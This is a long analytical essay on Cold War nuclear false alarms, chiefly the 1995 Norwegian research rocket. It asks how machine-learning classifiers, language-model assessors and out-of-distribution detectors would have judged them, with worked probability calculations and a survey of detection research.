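Soviet planners had considered launching on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. In the early 1980s they began moving towards launching while an attack was under way, but that procedure still relied on detecting explosions. Podvig finds no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on the 1983 alarm. He thinks the General Staff would probably have recognised the alarm as false even without Petrov's report, and that the alarm could at most have led to the preliminary command.

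An incident in January 1978 supports him. The commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a warning computer in training mode during an official's visit, without telling his superiors. The computer sent a simulated Chinese missile attack to all the higher command centres, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact, and nobody started the retaliation procedure. However, one incident in a calmer year is limited evidence of what the leaders would have done in the tense autumn of 1983.

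The distinction between classifying and deciding would remain even if a machine did both. Let *p* be the probability of an attack, *B* the loss from waiting if the attack is real, and *C* the loss from striking if it is not. Striking at once has the lower expected loss only if:

*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) > *C* ÷ *B*

If starting a nuclear war by mistake is 1,000 times as bad as waiting for confirmation of a real attack, *p* has to exceed 99.9% to justify a strike. The mistaken calculation with five independent reports gives only 62%. An algorithm could therefore classify the signal as a probable attack and still advise against a strike.

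Soviet planning also kept *B* fairly small, because the leaders could retaliate without launching their missiles at once. Podvig cites a document suggesting that the military expected only about 15% of its mobile missile launchers to survive an attack, but thought those could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

Putin's warning would apply better to a country that does launch on warning. Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine explicitly allows the use of nuclear weapons after "reliable data" on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies, and the 2024 version extends this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks these passages may mainly serve to make an attacker less certain of Russia's response, and that the basic procedure has probably stayed the same. If Russia did act on them, its leaders would no longer wait for explosions before ordering a launch,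 which would remove one safeguard against a classifier's mistake.

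## The Norwegian research rocket of January 1995

The Russian radar that raised the alarm on 25 January 1995 correctly measured a large rocket climbing away from the Norwegian coast at several kilometres per second. The mistake was to take the rocket for a weapon. Error checks and separate test computers would have made no difference, because no chip had failed and no test data had leaked. A classifier might have helped, since it identifies what a sensor has measured.

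### How the rocket came to resemble a Trident

According to Podvig, the rocket left Andøya, an island off northern Norway, at about 06:24 UTC. It flew towards the North Pole, through the field of view of the early-warning radar near Olenegorsk on the Kola peninsula. Postol's lecture slides, *A Route to Armageddon* (2022), give the planned timetable.

| Event | Seconds after launch | Altitude | Speed |
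|---|---|---|---|
| Second stage burns out | 17.5 | 7 km | 0.8 km/s |
| Third stage burns out | 55.4 | 58 km | 2.5 km/s |
| Nosecone comes off | 65 | 79 km | 2.4 km/s |
| Third stage separates | 70 | 90 km | 2.3 km/s |
| Fourth stage ignites | 74 | 99 km | 2.3 km/s |
| Fourth stage burns out | 92.6 | 156 km | 4.7 km/s |
| Highest point | 698 | 1,383 km | 1.5 km/s |

The radar stands about 730 km from Andøya. At that distance, the curve of the earth hides everything below an altitude of about 40 km. If the radar's lowest beam pointed 2° above the horizontal, the beam passed over everything below about 70 km.

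According to Forden and colleagues, the first two stages fell away too low for the radar to detect. The third stage also burned out too low, but momentum carried its empty casing above the radar's horizon, where it trailed the rest of the rocket at about the speed and distance of a Trident's discarded first stage. The fourth stage then climbed at a speed and altitude typical of a Trident burning its second stage, and the nosecone came off roughly where a Trident's does. The obvious difference was size, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995* points out that the radars' resolution was too low to measure the size of the stages.

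The rocket's course made it look more threatening because it crossed the route that a missile would take from the main Minuteman fields in the United States to Moscow. A Trident on the same course could have been carrying warheads to explode high above the Arctic and blind the Russian radars before the main attack.

The rocket resembled a Trident less closely in how its speed changed. Its fourth stage doubled its speed in 18.6 seconds, an acceleration of about 13 *g* (13 times that of a falling object). If a Trident's three stages burn for three minutes in total, or about a minute each, one stage would need only 4 *g* to gain the same speed. A Trident would also normally have fired its third stage next, while the research rocket had no more engines. A program that tracked the rocket for another minute or so could have used both differences to tell the two apart, provided the radar measured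 speed often and accurately enough.

### What is documented and what is inferred

Russia has never published the radar data or the output of its warning computers, so several parts of the usual story are reconstructions.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Norway announced the launch in advance | Documented in a diplomatic letter |
| A Russian radar detected the rocket | Undisputed |
| The warning system raised an alarm | Well supported, without published records |
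| Computers identified the rocket as a Trident | Mostly inferred from the flight path |
| The notice did not reach the radar crew | Inferred as the likeliest explanation |
| Satellites showed that no American ICBMs were flying | Inferred from the satellites' orbits |
| President Yeltsin used his nuclear briefcase during the alarm | Yeltsin's own claim, which Podvig disputes |

The identification matters most for the replay. Forden and colleagues only inferred the radar computers' alarm criteria, but the Union of Concerned Scientists states as fact that a computer matched the data against a database and identified the rocket as a "Trident". *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), Russia Matters' collection of Western and Russian accounts, provides some separate support. It quotes Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, who wrote in 1997 that the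 computers had classified the rocket as a combat missile, though the quoted passage does not name the type.

Accounts differ much more on how far the alarm went. Smithsonian magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile* repeats the popular version, in which submarine commanders received orders to prepare a nuclear response and Yeltsin consulted his advisers with the briefcase open. Sokov agreed that the alert reached the briefcase but wrote that it reportedly did not reach the launch crews at the missile bases.

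Podvig has become more sceptical that the alarm reached Yeltsin. Ten years after the event, he wrote in the PONARS Eurasia memo *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* that the alarm had apparently gone all the way up the chain of command. In 2020 he told Russia Matters that it was highly unlikely to have reached Yeltsin. In 2025 he added that no disinterested source with knowledge of the system had confirmed that anyone activated the briefcases that day, and that there is some evidence of a demonstration for Yeltsin the following day.

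Several people had reasons to exaggerate the incident. *Kommersant*, a Russian newspaper, suggested two days after the launch that the briefcase was a useful reminder of Russian power while the war in Chechnya was going badly. *Izvestia* reported in 1997 that the officers who ran missile warning were resisting a plan to put them under the missile forces. These motives make Yeltsin's word weak evidence for the briefcase story, though they don't prove it false.

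### A choice among known missiles

The basic single-sensor detector outputs "launch" or "no launch". Here "launch" would have been correct but of little use, since the officers needed to know what had been launched. For this case, the detector therefore also classifies the missile by type, as existing warning systems do. Postol describes how ground stations for American satellites compare each track with those of known targets and use a "best fit" to estimate the missile type. This method selects the closest known target even if none is a good match.

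A neural network with a fixed list of classes usually works in a similar way. It computes a raw score for each class, and a final step called softmax turns the scores into confidences:

confidence in a class = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all classes

The division makes the confidences add up to 1. In the following example, which uses invented scores, a detector trained on four kinds of missile receives the track of a real Trident and then the track of the research rocket.

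| Class | Score, real Trident | Score, research rocket | Confidence in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trident | 10 | 5 | 0.920 |
| Other submarine-launched missile | 7 | 2 | 0.046 |
| Minuteman | 6 | 1 | 0.017 |
| MX (another American ICBM) | 6 | 1 | 0.017 |
| Total | | | 1.000 |

The research rocket fits every class worse than the real Trident does, so each of its scores is five points lower. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the five-point drop cancels out and both tracks get 92% for "Trident". The officer would see the same number for a missile the detector was trained on and a rocket it wasn't. In a real network, the raw scores may not even fall for an unfamiliar object.

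Calibrating the detector on missiles would not have helped, because the calibration would have covered only objects on the detector's list. Engineers can add an "unknown" answer in various ways, but without one the detector could not have classified a research rocket correctly.

### Adding research rockets to the training data

By 1995, scientists had launched more than 600 rockets from Andøya. Russian engineers could have collected the tracks of those that rose high enough for radar to detect and labeled them as a separate class, so that the detector could at least have classified a launch as harmless.

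A detector with a "research rocket" class would probably still have misclassified the rocket of 25 January. Podvig notes that the Black Brant XII was much larger than anything launched from the site before. The detector would have learned from the smaller rockets to associate research rockets with low speed and altitude, while everything fast and high in its examples was a missile or a space launcher. If the new class scored 3, second to "Trident" at 5, the confidence in "Trident" would fall from 92% to 82%, and "research rocket" would get 11%.

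The launch position would have been a better clue. When the nosecone came off, the rocket was only 28 km horizontally from the launch site, so the radar could have traced its path back to somewhere near Andøya. A detector given this position could have learned that hundreds of rockets from there were harmless, and might have rejected the alarm. But the coast of Norway is also a plausible place for an American submarine, and because the detector would have had no examples of a Trident launched from there, it could have learned to dismiss a real one.

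Engineers today have better training examples. Another Black Brant XII was launched from Andøya in 2010, and if a Russian radar recorded it, engineers could train the detector on nearly the same track as in 1995. The detector might then reject the alarm, although one flight is very little training data. Engineers could also simulate flights from the scientists' published timetable. For any of this to have helped in 1995, someone would have had to think of the Black Brant XII before it flew, and the same would be true for the next new rocket.

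### What the other sensors showed

The fusion classifier would also have received the satellite feeds. Forden and colleagues think that Russia had all nine Oko satellites in place in January 1995, along with several in geostationary orbit, and that its leaders almost certainly knew that no American ICBMs were in flight. The radar had detected a single rocket flying away from Russia.

The last engine stopped 93 seconds after launch, and from then on only gravity determined the rocket's path. The radar's computers could then work out where it would land. The planned landing point was in the Arctic Ocean, 1,829 km from Andøya. An officer later told *Izvestia* that the path led towards Spitsbergen, a Norwegian island in the Arctic, and therefore called for no extraordinary action.

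A fusion classifier trained on simulated mass attacks would probably have classified the event as he did. Its attack examples would have contained hundreds of missiles, most of them heading for Russia, and this event had neither feature.

The satellites would have been less useful for identifying the rocket itself. Forden and colleagues judge that Russia could not reliably tell whether Tridents were coming from the Atlantic or the Pacific. A satellite with a view of the Norwegian Sea might have strengthened the alarm by detecting the exhaust, but it could also have timed the engines. The first two stages burned out below 7 km, too low for most warning satellites to detect. The satellite would then have recorded 32 seconds of exhaust, a 19-second gap and another 19 seconds of exhaust, much less than the roughly three minutes expected of a long-range missile. These times would have been good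 evidence against "Trident" for a classifier trained on burn times, but a classifier that only counted how many sensors detected a hot rocket would have assigned "Trident" a higher probability.

### The theory of a blinding strike

Each of the reassuring facts would have been the same if the United States had planned to blind the Russian radars first. A blinding strike needs only one missile, and because it explodes in space, its course doesn't have to lead to Russia. The ICBMs meant to follow it might not have taken off yet.

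Postol explains that X-rays from a nuclear explosion in space strip electrons from atoms in the air at 60 to 80 km, creating a layer that absorbs radar signals. In 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 km above the Pacific, lighting up the sky over Honolulu, nearly 800 miles away. Postol says a radar could not have searched through the affected region for tens of minutes. Russian early-warning radars are especially vulnerable to this absorption because they use low frequencies, which make warheads easier to detect.

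The Russian military was studying this kind of blinding strike at the time, according to a 2018 *Nezavisimaya Gazeta* report quoted by Russia Matters. Designers who knew of that work would probably have included such strikes in the simulated attacks they used for training. The classifier would then have learned that a single missile over the Arctic can begin an attack even when the satellite picture is empty.

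To calculate how much weight the empty satellite picture should carry, suppose that the satellites would show no ICBMs in only 1% of attacks that began with an ICBM launch, but in every attack that began with a blinding strike. Suppose also that they never show any when there is no attack.

| Share of attacks that begin with a blinding strike | Chance of an empty satellite picture in an attack | Effect on the odds of an attack |
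|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | Divided by 100 |
| One in ten | 11% | Divided by 9 |
| Half | 51% | Divided by 2 |

Nobody can measure the share in the first column. In a learned classifier, it would depend on how many blinding strikes the engineers had put into the simulator, so the result on the officer's screen would partly reflect the engineers' opinion of American strategy.

The theory becomes less plausible as the minutes pass, at least for ICBMs. Postol's slides analyze a one-megaton explosion at 1,350 km, which the rocket would have reached about ten minutes after launch. If the radars were blind for the next 30 minutes, an ICBM with a 30-minute flight would have had to launch by minute 10 to land before they recovered. The Oko satellites, which the explosion was not meant to blind, would have detected its exhaust. An empty satellite picture at minute 10 is therefore much stronger evidence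 against an ICBM attack than the same picture at minute 2. Forden and colleagues cite a report that Russian leaders followed the rocket for about ten minutes, until it was close to its highest point.

This reasoning doesn't cover Trident missiles launched from the Atlantic, which could have followed later and unseen. Forden and colleagues estimate that, without a blinding strike, these missiles could destroy Moscow less than ten minutes after a radar first detected them. That puts pressure on officers to decide early. A faster classifier would relieve little of this pressure, because Postol allows only one minute for the radars to detect, track and characterise their targets, out of the 7 to 13 minutes that Russia would need to launch its silo-based missiles under attack.

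*Nezavisimaya Gazeta* wrote that the military dismissed the danger because the rocket was not approaching Russian territory and so could not blind the radars. Postol's analysis suggests otherwise, since an explosion high above the route of the incoming missiles could blind the radars. The officers may have had better calculations than the newspaper reported, or reached the right conclusion through a bad argument.

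### Launch notices as data

Norway had supplied the most useful evidence a month earlier. Its foreign ministry wrote to the embassies in Oslo on 21 December 1994 to announce three research rockets, one of them a four-stage Black Brant XII. (The Norwegian scientist Kolbjørn Adolfsen dates the notice to 14 December in tportal's *Jedna norveška raketa i ruski 'nuklearni kovčeg'*, a Croatian article based on a BBC report.) The letter gave the position of the launch site, the areas where each stage would fall, and a launch window of 5 a.m. to noon local time on any day from 15 January to 10 February. The rocket took off at 7:24 a.m.

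The notice did not give the rocket's altitude or speed, and Adolfsen thought that its unusually high path had added to the confusion. But a careful reader could have told from the landing distances that this was not a routine launch. The last stage of the Black Brant was to land more than 1,800 km away, near the North Pole, while the small weather rockets listed in the same letter were to come down about 100 km away.

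A language-model assessor with this letter among its background reports should have rejected the alarm easily. It could have compared the launch site, the time and the predicted point of impact with the radar track, and all three would have matched. The point of impact is the strongest check. The launch window covers 189 hours, so a match in time alone is weak evidence.

Podvig thinks the radar operators, and perhaps the early-warning command centre, never received the notice. If so, a machine-learning assessor at the radar would not have had it either. Norway had not asked for a reply, so it could not know that the notice had failed to reach them.

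A classifier trained on data in which nearly every harmless launch comes with a notice learns to treat a launch without one as suspicious. If 99% of notices arrive and attackers never send any, an attack is 100 times as likely as a harmless launch to come without a notice. If the post loses one notice in ten, the factor is only 10. A system trained on archives in which clerks eventually filed every letter would use the factor of 100 even in an office that receives only nine notices in ten.

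The replay leaves out false notices, but a real warning system has to account for them. The country that might attack writes the notice, and an announced research flight to 1,400 km would be good cover for a blinding strike. A safer rule is to let a notice explain only one object on the announced path. Any second rocket, or a departure from the path, should count fully as evidence of an attack. Even then, the announced rocket could carry a bomb in its nosecone, so the weight given to a notice has to depend on relations between the two countries.

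An assessor could not safely have relied on news reports. The Russian news agency Interfax reported on the day of the launch that missile defences had intercepted the rocket, and Podvig writes that it withdrew the story about an hour later. Russia had no missile defences in the region. According to the Oslo Nuclear Project, which drew on Norwegian archives, the report shocked officials in Norway. An assessor that treated the Interfax report as confirmation would have concluded that Russia was already shooting at an enemy missile.

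The Jamestown Foundation's *Norwegian Missile Launch a “Routine” Event This Time* reports that in the next comparable case, in January 1999, Russian sensors detected another Norwegian research rocket and identified it as no threat. The article suggests that the warning computers had become better at distinguishing harmless launches from threatening ones. But Norway had again sent a notice, and Podvig says that Norway had improved its notification procedures after 1995. A notice that reached the right officials would explain the result equally well.

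### The verdicts

| System | Trained on data from before the alarm | Trained on all data up to today, except the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Single-sensor detector on the radar | Probably confirmed | Possibly rejected |
| Fusion classifier trained only on mass attacks | Probably rejected | Probably rejected |
| Fusion classifier also trained on blinding strikes | Possibly confirmed at first | Possibly confirmed at first |
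| Language-model assessor with the launch notice | Probably rejected | Probably rejected |
| Language-model assessor without the notice | Uncertain | Uncertain |

The conclusion about the single-sensor detector is better supported than the historical account. It depends only on the flight path, which NASA's radar tracked, and the physics of what Olenegorsk could detect. It does not depend on whether the Russian computers ever produced the word "Trident".

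A detector error would probably not have led to a launch. Podvig told Russia Matters that the Russian system was not designed to launch in response to a single missile, and he rated the incident's danger at three out of ten. The second fusion classifier is more worrying because it would have reported the single missile to the command posts as the start of a larger attack.

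## Whether a system can recognise input unlike its training data

The detector in the Norwegian example reported 92% for "Trident" because a Trident was the least bad match on its list. A second program, called a *novelty detector*, could check whether an input resembles the training data at all. It flags inputs of a kind missing from that data, which researchers call *out-of-distribution*, instead of classifying them.

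### Confidence far from the training data

Suppose that a classifier receives a single measurement, *x*, and has two classes. In its training data, "background" readings follow a bell curve centred on 0, and "plume" readings, from rocket exhaust, follow one centred on 4. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, and the classes are equally common. The height of such a curve at a distance *d* from its centre is proportional to e^(−*d*²/2), so the logarithm of the odds of "plume" is:

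log-odds = *x*²/2 − (*x* − 4)²/2 = 4*x* − 8

At *x* = 2, halfway between the centres, the log-odds are 0 and the confidence in "plume" is 50%. At *x* = 4, a typical plume, it is 99.97%. At *x* = 10 the log-odds reach 32, and the probability of "background" is about 1 in 80 trillion. But a reading of 10 lies six standard deviations from the centre of the plumes, and only one plume in a billion would give a reading that high. An engineer would suspect a broken sensor or a third kind of source. The classifier remains confident in "plume" because it only compares its two explanations, and "background" fits the reading even worse.

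Neural networks have the same weakness. Most are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that such networks almost always give high confidence far from the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) outlines the reason. The units divide all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the scores are linear functions of the input. An input that keeps moving in one direction ends up in a region that extends without limit in that direction. There the gap between the two highest scores normally grows with distance, as 4*x* − 8 does, and the confidence approaches 100%. A real sensor has a maximum reading, which limits the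 effect, but the example reached high confidence at only *x* = 10.

Changing the training can help. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence on inputs far from the training data, which barely affected their accuracy on familiar images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a "none of these" class and proves that it dominates the others far from the training data. In the one-measurement example, this class could be a wide bell curve, centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 10 and a prior probability of 1%. The confidence in "plume" at *x* = 10 then falls to about 1 in 100,000, but at *x* = 7, three standard deviations from a typical plume, it is still 86%.

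### How novelty detectors work

Many detectors leave the classifier unchanged and calculate a separate score for each input. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) traces the simplest to a 2017 paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel. This detector flags an input if its highest class probability is low. It finds ambiguous inputs, which are not necessarily novel, so it would flag *x* = 2 and pass *x* = 10.

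Energy scores, which date from 2020, use the network's raw scores instead of the softmax confidences:

energy = −log(sum of e^(score) over all classes)

An input with low energy is treated as familiar. Unlike softmax, energy depends on the overall level of the raw scores. In the Norwegian example, the real Trident has an energy of −10.1 and the research rocket −5.1, so a threshold between those values would separate them. The threshold works only because the example assumed lower raw scores for the rocket, which standard training does not guarantee.

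Distance scores compare the input with the training data directly. The Mahalanobis distance, used in a 2018 detector, takes into account how much each measurement normally varies and how the measurements vary together:

squared distance = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the centre of the nearest class and *Σ* is the covariance matrix, which describes the variation. With one measurement, the distance is the number of standard deviations from *μ*. Another version measures the distance to the nearest training examples. Practitioners usually apply both versions to a network's features, the internal values it calculates shortly before its answer.

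| *x* | Highest class probability | Energy, from scores of 0 and 4*x* − 8 | Distance from nearest centre | Training examples at least as far away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | −0.7 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 4 | 99.97% | −8 | 0 | 100% |
| 6 | 99.99999% | −16 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 10 | Practically 100% | −32 | 6 | 1 in a billion |

The first two scores rank *x* = 10 as the most familiar reading in the table. Only distance exposes it.

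Engineers can also train several networks from different starting weights and measure how much they disagree. If *H* is the entropy of a set of probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, then:

disagreement = *H*(average of the networks' probabilities) − average of their individual *H*

If two networks both give "launch" 50%, both treat the input as ambiguous and their disagreement is 0. If one gives 99% and the other 1%, their disagreement is 0.92 bits out of a possible 1. Disagreement therefore separates ambiguity from novelty better than the highest probability does, but only if the training data allows the networks to learn different functions. In the one-measurement example, every network would learn a line close to 4*x* − 8, so they would all agree at *x* = 10.

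Conformal prediction turns any of these scores into a test with a known rate of false flags. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe the procedure. Engineers set aside some familiar recordings as a calibration set and give each one a novelty score, such as its distance from the training data. For a new input, the program calculates:

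*p* = calibration recordings with a score at least as high ÷ all calibration recordings

The program flags the input if *p* is below a chosen limit, such as 1%. With that limit, it will flag at most about 1% of new harmless events if they come from the same source as the calibration recordings, whichever novelty score it uses. This guarantee doesn't cover how many novel inputs the program will catch. A limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 10,000 recordings, which would take five years to collect at 2,000 events a year.

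A method described by Cai and Koutsoukos could combine the results from a satellite's repeated sweeps of a source. One version multiplies a running total by 0.5 ÷ √*p* after each observation. An ordinary *p* of 0.5 shrinks the total by a factor of 0.71, while a *p* of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, so five such observations multiply it by 3,125. If the observations are independent and resemble the training data, the chance that the total ever reaches 1,000 times its starting value is at most 1 in 1,000. But sweeps across the same cloud are not independent, so one rare but familiar cloud could raise the total as much as an unfamiliar source would.

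### Measured performance

Researchers mostly test novelty detectors on photographs. They train a classifier on one collection and check whether the detector can tell its pictures from those in another. The second collection is called *near* if its subjects resemble those in the first, and *far* if its pictures are very different, such as handwritten digits or close-ups of textures. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that the detector rates a random novel picture as more unusual than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%.

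*CORE* (2026) reports results for a network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Averaging them over its two near and six far collections gives:

| Detector | AUROC, near | AUROC, far |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 79.3% | 77.9% |
| Energy | 79.8% | 80.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 58.5% | 68.9% |

Mahalanobis distance came last here, although distance worked best in the one-measurement example. Training may have removed the features that would make novel pictures stand out, since the network did not need them to tell its 100 classes apart.

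"Far" describes how different the pictures look to people, but a network's scores may not reflect that difference. In *AOE* (2026), the highest class probability did slightly better on far pictures than on near ones with a network trained on ten classes (90.7% against 88.0%), but worse with one trained on 100 classes (77.8% against 80.3%).

A model with much broader training does far better on very different inputs. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar collection, it reached 99.97% on handwritten digits, compared with 62% to 73% for the four detectors in the table. On photographs more similar to CIFAR-100, it reached 84.2%. CLIP's training data probably included digits, so they were new only to the classification task. Engineers are unlikely to have an equally broad collection of infrared recordings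 to train on.

Methods that improve detection of inputs far from the training data don't always improve detection of inputs near it. The method in *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) greatly improved detection on far datasets, especially textures, but consistently worsened it on SSB-hard, a difficult near dataset.

Krumpl and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing 21 detectors on 56 networks that had the same architecture but different training. None of the detectors relied on disagreement among several networks. How far the pictures were from the training data (near, far or more extreme) explained 34% of the variation in the results, and near pictures were the hardest to detect. The pairing of detector and network explained another 21%, and no detector was best in every case. Detection improved with the networks' classification accuracy up to the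 level of a standard network, then declined slightly.

In tests by Krumpl and colleagues, the highest class probability separated novel pictures from correctly classified familiar ones with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified familiar ones with only 67.7%. A similar detector in a warning system would often flag weak, harmless tracks because they are hard to classify. Krumpl and colleagues also tuned some of the detectors on a validation set that included novel pictures. Developers of warning systems lack this advantage because they cannot tune a detector on a fault that has not happened yet.

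An AUROC of 80% may sound respectable, but a warning crew can tolerate only a few false flags. Assume again that scores follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the system judges 2,000 events a year. The share of novel inputs caught is then:

| AUROC | With 20 false flags a year | With one false flag in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 97% | 63% | 14% |
| 99.97% | 99% | 87% |

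The bell-curve assumption can be checked against two CLIP results for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A detector can err by flagging familiar inputs or by passing novel ones. When one of these error rates was held to 5%, the other was 61% for a collection similar to ImageNet and 18% for textures. The bell curves predict 59% and 17%.

RTVI quotes the political scientist Nathan Orlando as arguing that the slightest departure from standard procedure can paralyse or deceive an AI system. The measurements support him for inputs close to the training data, but a good detector can work much better than he suggests when inputs are very different.

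### What theory rules out

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that no method can learn to detect novel inputs in every situation, however much familiar data it receives.

The one-measurement example shows why. Two worlds could have the same background and plume readings but differ in what a new kind of gas flare measures: about 4, like a plume, in the first world and about 10 in the second. If flares are common, the best detector for the first world flags readings near 4, even though it then flags some plumes, while the best detector for the second lets readings near 4 pass. The training data contain no flares and are the same in both worlds, so a learning method has no basis for choosing between the two detectors, and more recordings of background and plumes would not provide one.

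Here the flare and the plume overlap. Fang and colleagues show that detection can be impossible to learn even without any overlap. The fully connected neural networks they study can learn it in the general no-overlap case only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital sensor data meet this condition, but that is little practical help because twelve brightness readings with 1,024 levels each can form about 10³⁶ different tracks.

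Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which novelty detection is learnable, including image tasks where novel pictures clearly differ from familiar ones in subject and style. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the earlier theory highly pessimistic. They distinguish between uniform learnability, where one amount of data is enough for every case, and non-uniform learnability, where the amount can depend on the case. Several negative results become positive under the second definition. Engineers building a warning system would still need to know which case they were in to tell whether they had collected enough data.

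### The four alarms

A novelty detector trained on similar simulations would probably not have flagged the simulated attack of November 1979 as unfamiliar. A detector calibrated only on real peacetime recordings would have flagged it, but would also have flagged any real mass attack.

In June 1980, a novelty detector inside NORAD would have found nothing unusual, because only the outgoing messages were wrong. A detector at SAC trained only on routine messages would have flagged the first appearance of the digit 2 in a field that normally held a zero. A simple rule could have done the same, but neither could have distinguished a failed chip from two real missiles.

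The sunlight of September 1983 is the most promising case for recognising unfamiliar input. In the earlier brightness example, exhausts measured about 10 and the reflection 15. If the exhausts in the training data had a standard deviation of 1, a distance score would put the reflection five standard deviations away and flag it. With a standard deviation of 3, the reflection would be less than two away and would probably pass. A check based on the highest class probability would have missed it in either case, because the detector gave "launch" a probability of 99.998%. If a reflection were exactly as bright as an exhaust, the detector would have to use movement to tell them apart.

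The rocket of January 1995 would have been hard to recognise as unfamiliar because it resembled the missiles in the training data. A distance score that included acceleration might have flagged it, because the rocket's fourth stage accelerated about three times as hard as a Trident would. If the detector did no better than those tested on photographs similar to their training data, it would have had roughly a 13% chance of flagging the rocket when set to allow 20 false flags a year. This figure is only a rough guide because nobody has published such a test on missile tracks.

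### A first attack would also be new

No sensor has ever recorded a mass nuclear attack, so the first one would be unlike anything in the recordings. A system that flags unfamiliar input would therefore flag both a real attack and a new kind of fault, and the flag would not distinguish between them.

Each country had two publicly known serious alarms from new causes between 1979 and 1995, or about one every eight years. Suppose that this rate continues, that the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 per year, and that the detector flags every attack, every new fault and 20 ordinary events a year.

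| Events considered | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| All 2,000 events a year | 1 in 2 million |
| All flagged events | About 1 in 20,000 |
| Flagged events left after officers dismiss the ordinary ones | About 1 in 126 |

A flag makes an attack more likely, because most ordinary harmless events are not flagged. It would therefore be dangerous to program the system to treat every flagged input as "no attack". But treating every flagged input as an attack would be wrong about 125 times out of 126, even after officers had dismissed the ordinary events. The detector flags both attacks and new faults, so the flag alone cannot distinguish between them.

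The problem is less severe for a single track. Countries have recorded many test launches, so one missile in an attack may look familiar even if hundreds together do not. Suppose that a single-sensor detector flags 5% of real missiles and 50% of mirror-like reflections as unfamiliar. A flag then cuts the odds that the track is a missile rather than a reflection by a factor of 10. This calculation fails for a new type of missile, which the detector might flag as readily as a reflection.

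Engineers could add simulated attacks to the detector's training data so that it would be less likely to flag a real attack as unfamiliar. But the detector would then also accept test data that leaked into the live system, as happened in 1979, and it would still flag a real attack that differed from the simulations.

### Passing the case to people

Defenders of novelty detectors could accept all this and still argue that a flag is useful without settling the question, because it can remove an unjustified figure of 99.998% from the screen and prompt people to investigate. Cai and Koutsoukos intend their detector to be used this way, with control passing to a different system or to human supervision.

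People can obtain evidence that the classifier never received. In the autumn of 1960, the new BMEWS radar in Greenland reported echoes from the moon as an attack, though its requirements had called for it to reject false alarms from meteors and the atmosphere, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*. Stone and Banner's *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets* describes how a captain at the site switched off the transmitter, saw the echoes stop and correctly concluded that they came from the moon.

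The reply is good as long as there is time to investigate. Cai and Koutsoukos tested their detector on simulated self-driving cars, and it detected unfamiliar rain in less than a second. A car can brake while someone takes over, but missiles would keep flying while officers investigated a warning.

In memoirs quoted by the National Security Archive, Robert Gates, a former Secretary of Defense, gives the President three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, gives perhaps ten. If leaders need seven minutes, 25 to 30 minutes of satellite warning leave 18 to 23 for an investigation, 15 minutes of radar warning leave eight, and three to seven minutes of warning of a submarine launch leave none. These figures don't subtract the time needed to send and carry out an order.

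The November 1979 conference took almost six minutes to dismiss the alarm, which would fit into the first two cases. Russian leaders reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes in 1995, which would fit only into the first. Wright also expects that some surprises too rare to have happened yet could confuse a warning centre's staff for longer than the known ones did.

In peacetime, the investigations would take little time. Twenty false flags a year, at six minutes each, would take two hours. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of the Space Force's 6,500 monthly events, it would produce 65 false flags a month, or about two a day. In a crisis, exercises and jamming could raise the rate to 10%, and officers would face more than 20 flags a day. If they raised the threshold to reduce the number of flags, the detector would catch fewer of the new faults it was meant to find.

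Officers could save time by alerting leaders while they investigate a flag, but leaders would then hear about more false alarms. Delay matters most to a government that plans to launch before the warheads arrive, because time spent investigating leaves its leaders less time to decide.

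## How the doubters reasoned and whether a machine could do the same

Officers who receive a flagged warning have to judge it by means other than the classifier. People did this in all four alarms, and some of their reasoning is on record. A programmer could turn part of it into rules, but the rest depended on beliefs about the enemy that may have been wrong.

### The recorded reasons

In November 1979 and June 1980, American officers doubted the warnings mainly because their displays contradicted the satellites and radars. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start. The officers had an interest in looking competent, but their claim fits Brown's account, in which inconsistencies appeared at NORAD after about a minute.

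Brzezinski seems to have had no such doubts when an aide's call woke him on one of the two dates. In Robert Gates's retelling, the aide reported 250 missiles, and Brzezinski said he would wait for confirmation of the launch and the targets before calling the President. A second call raised the number to 2,200. By then Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back, and he was a minute away from calling Carter when the aide rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

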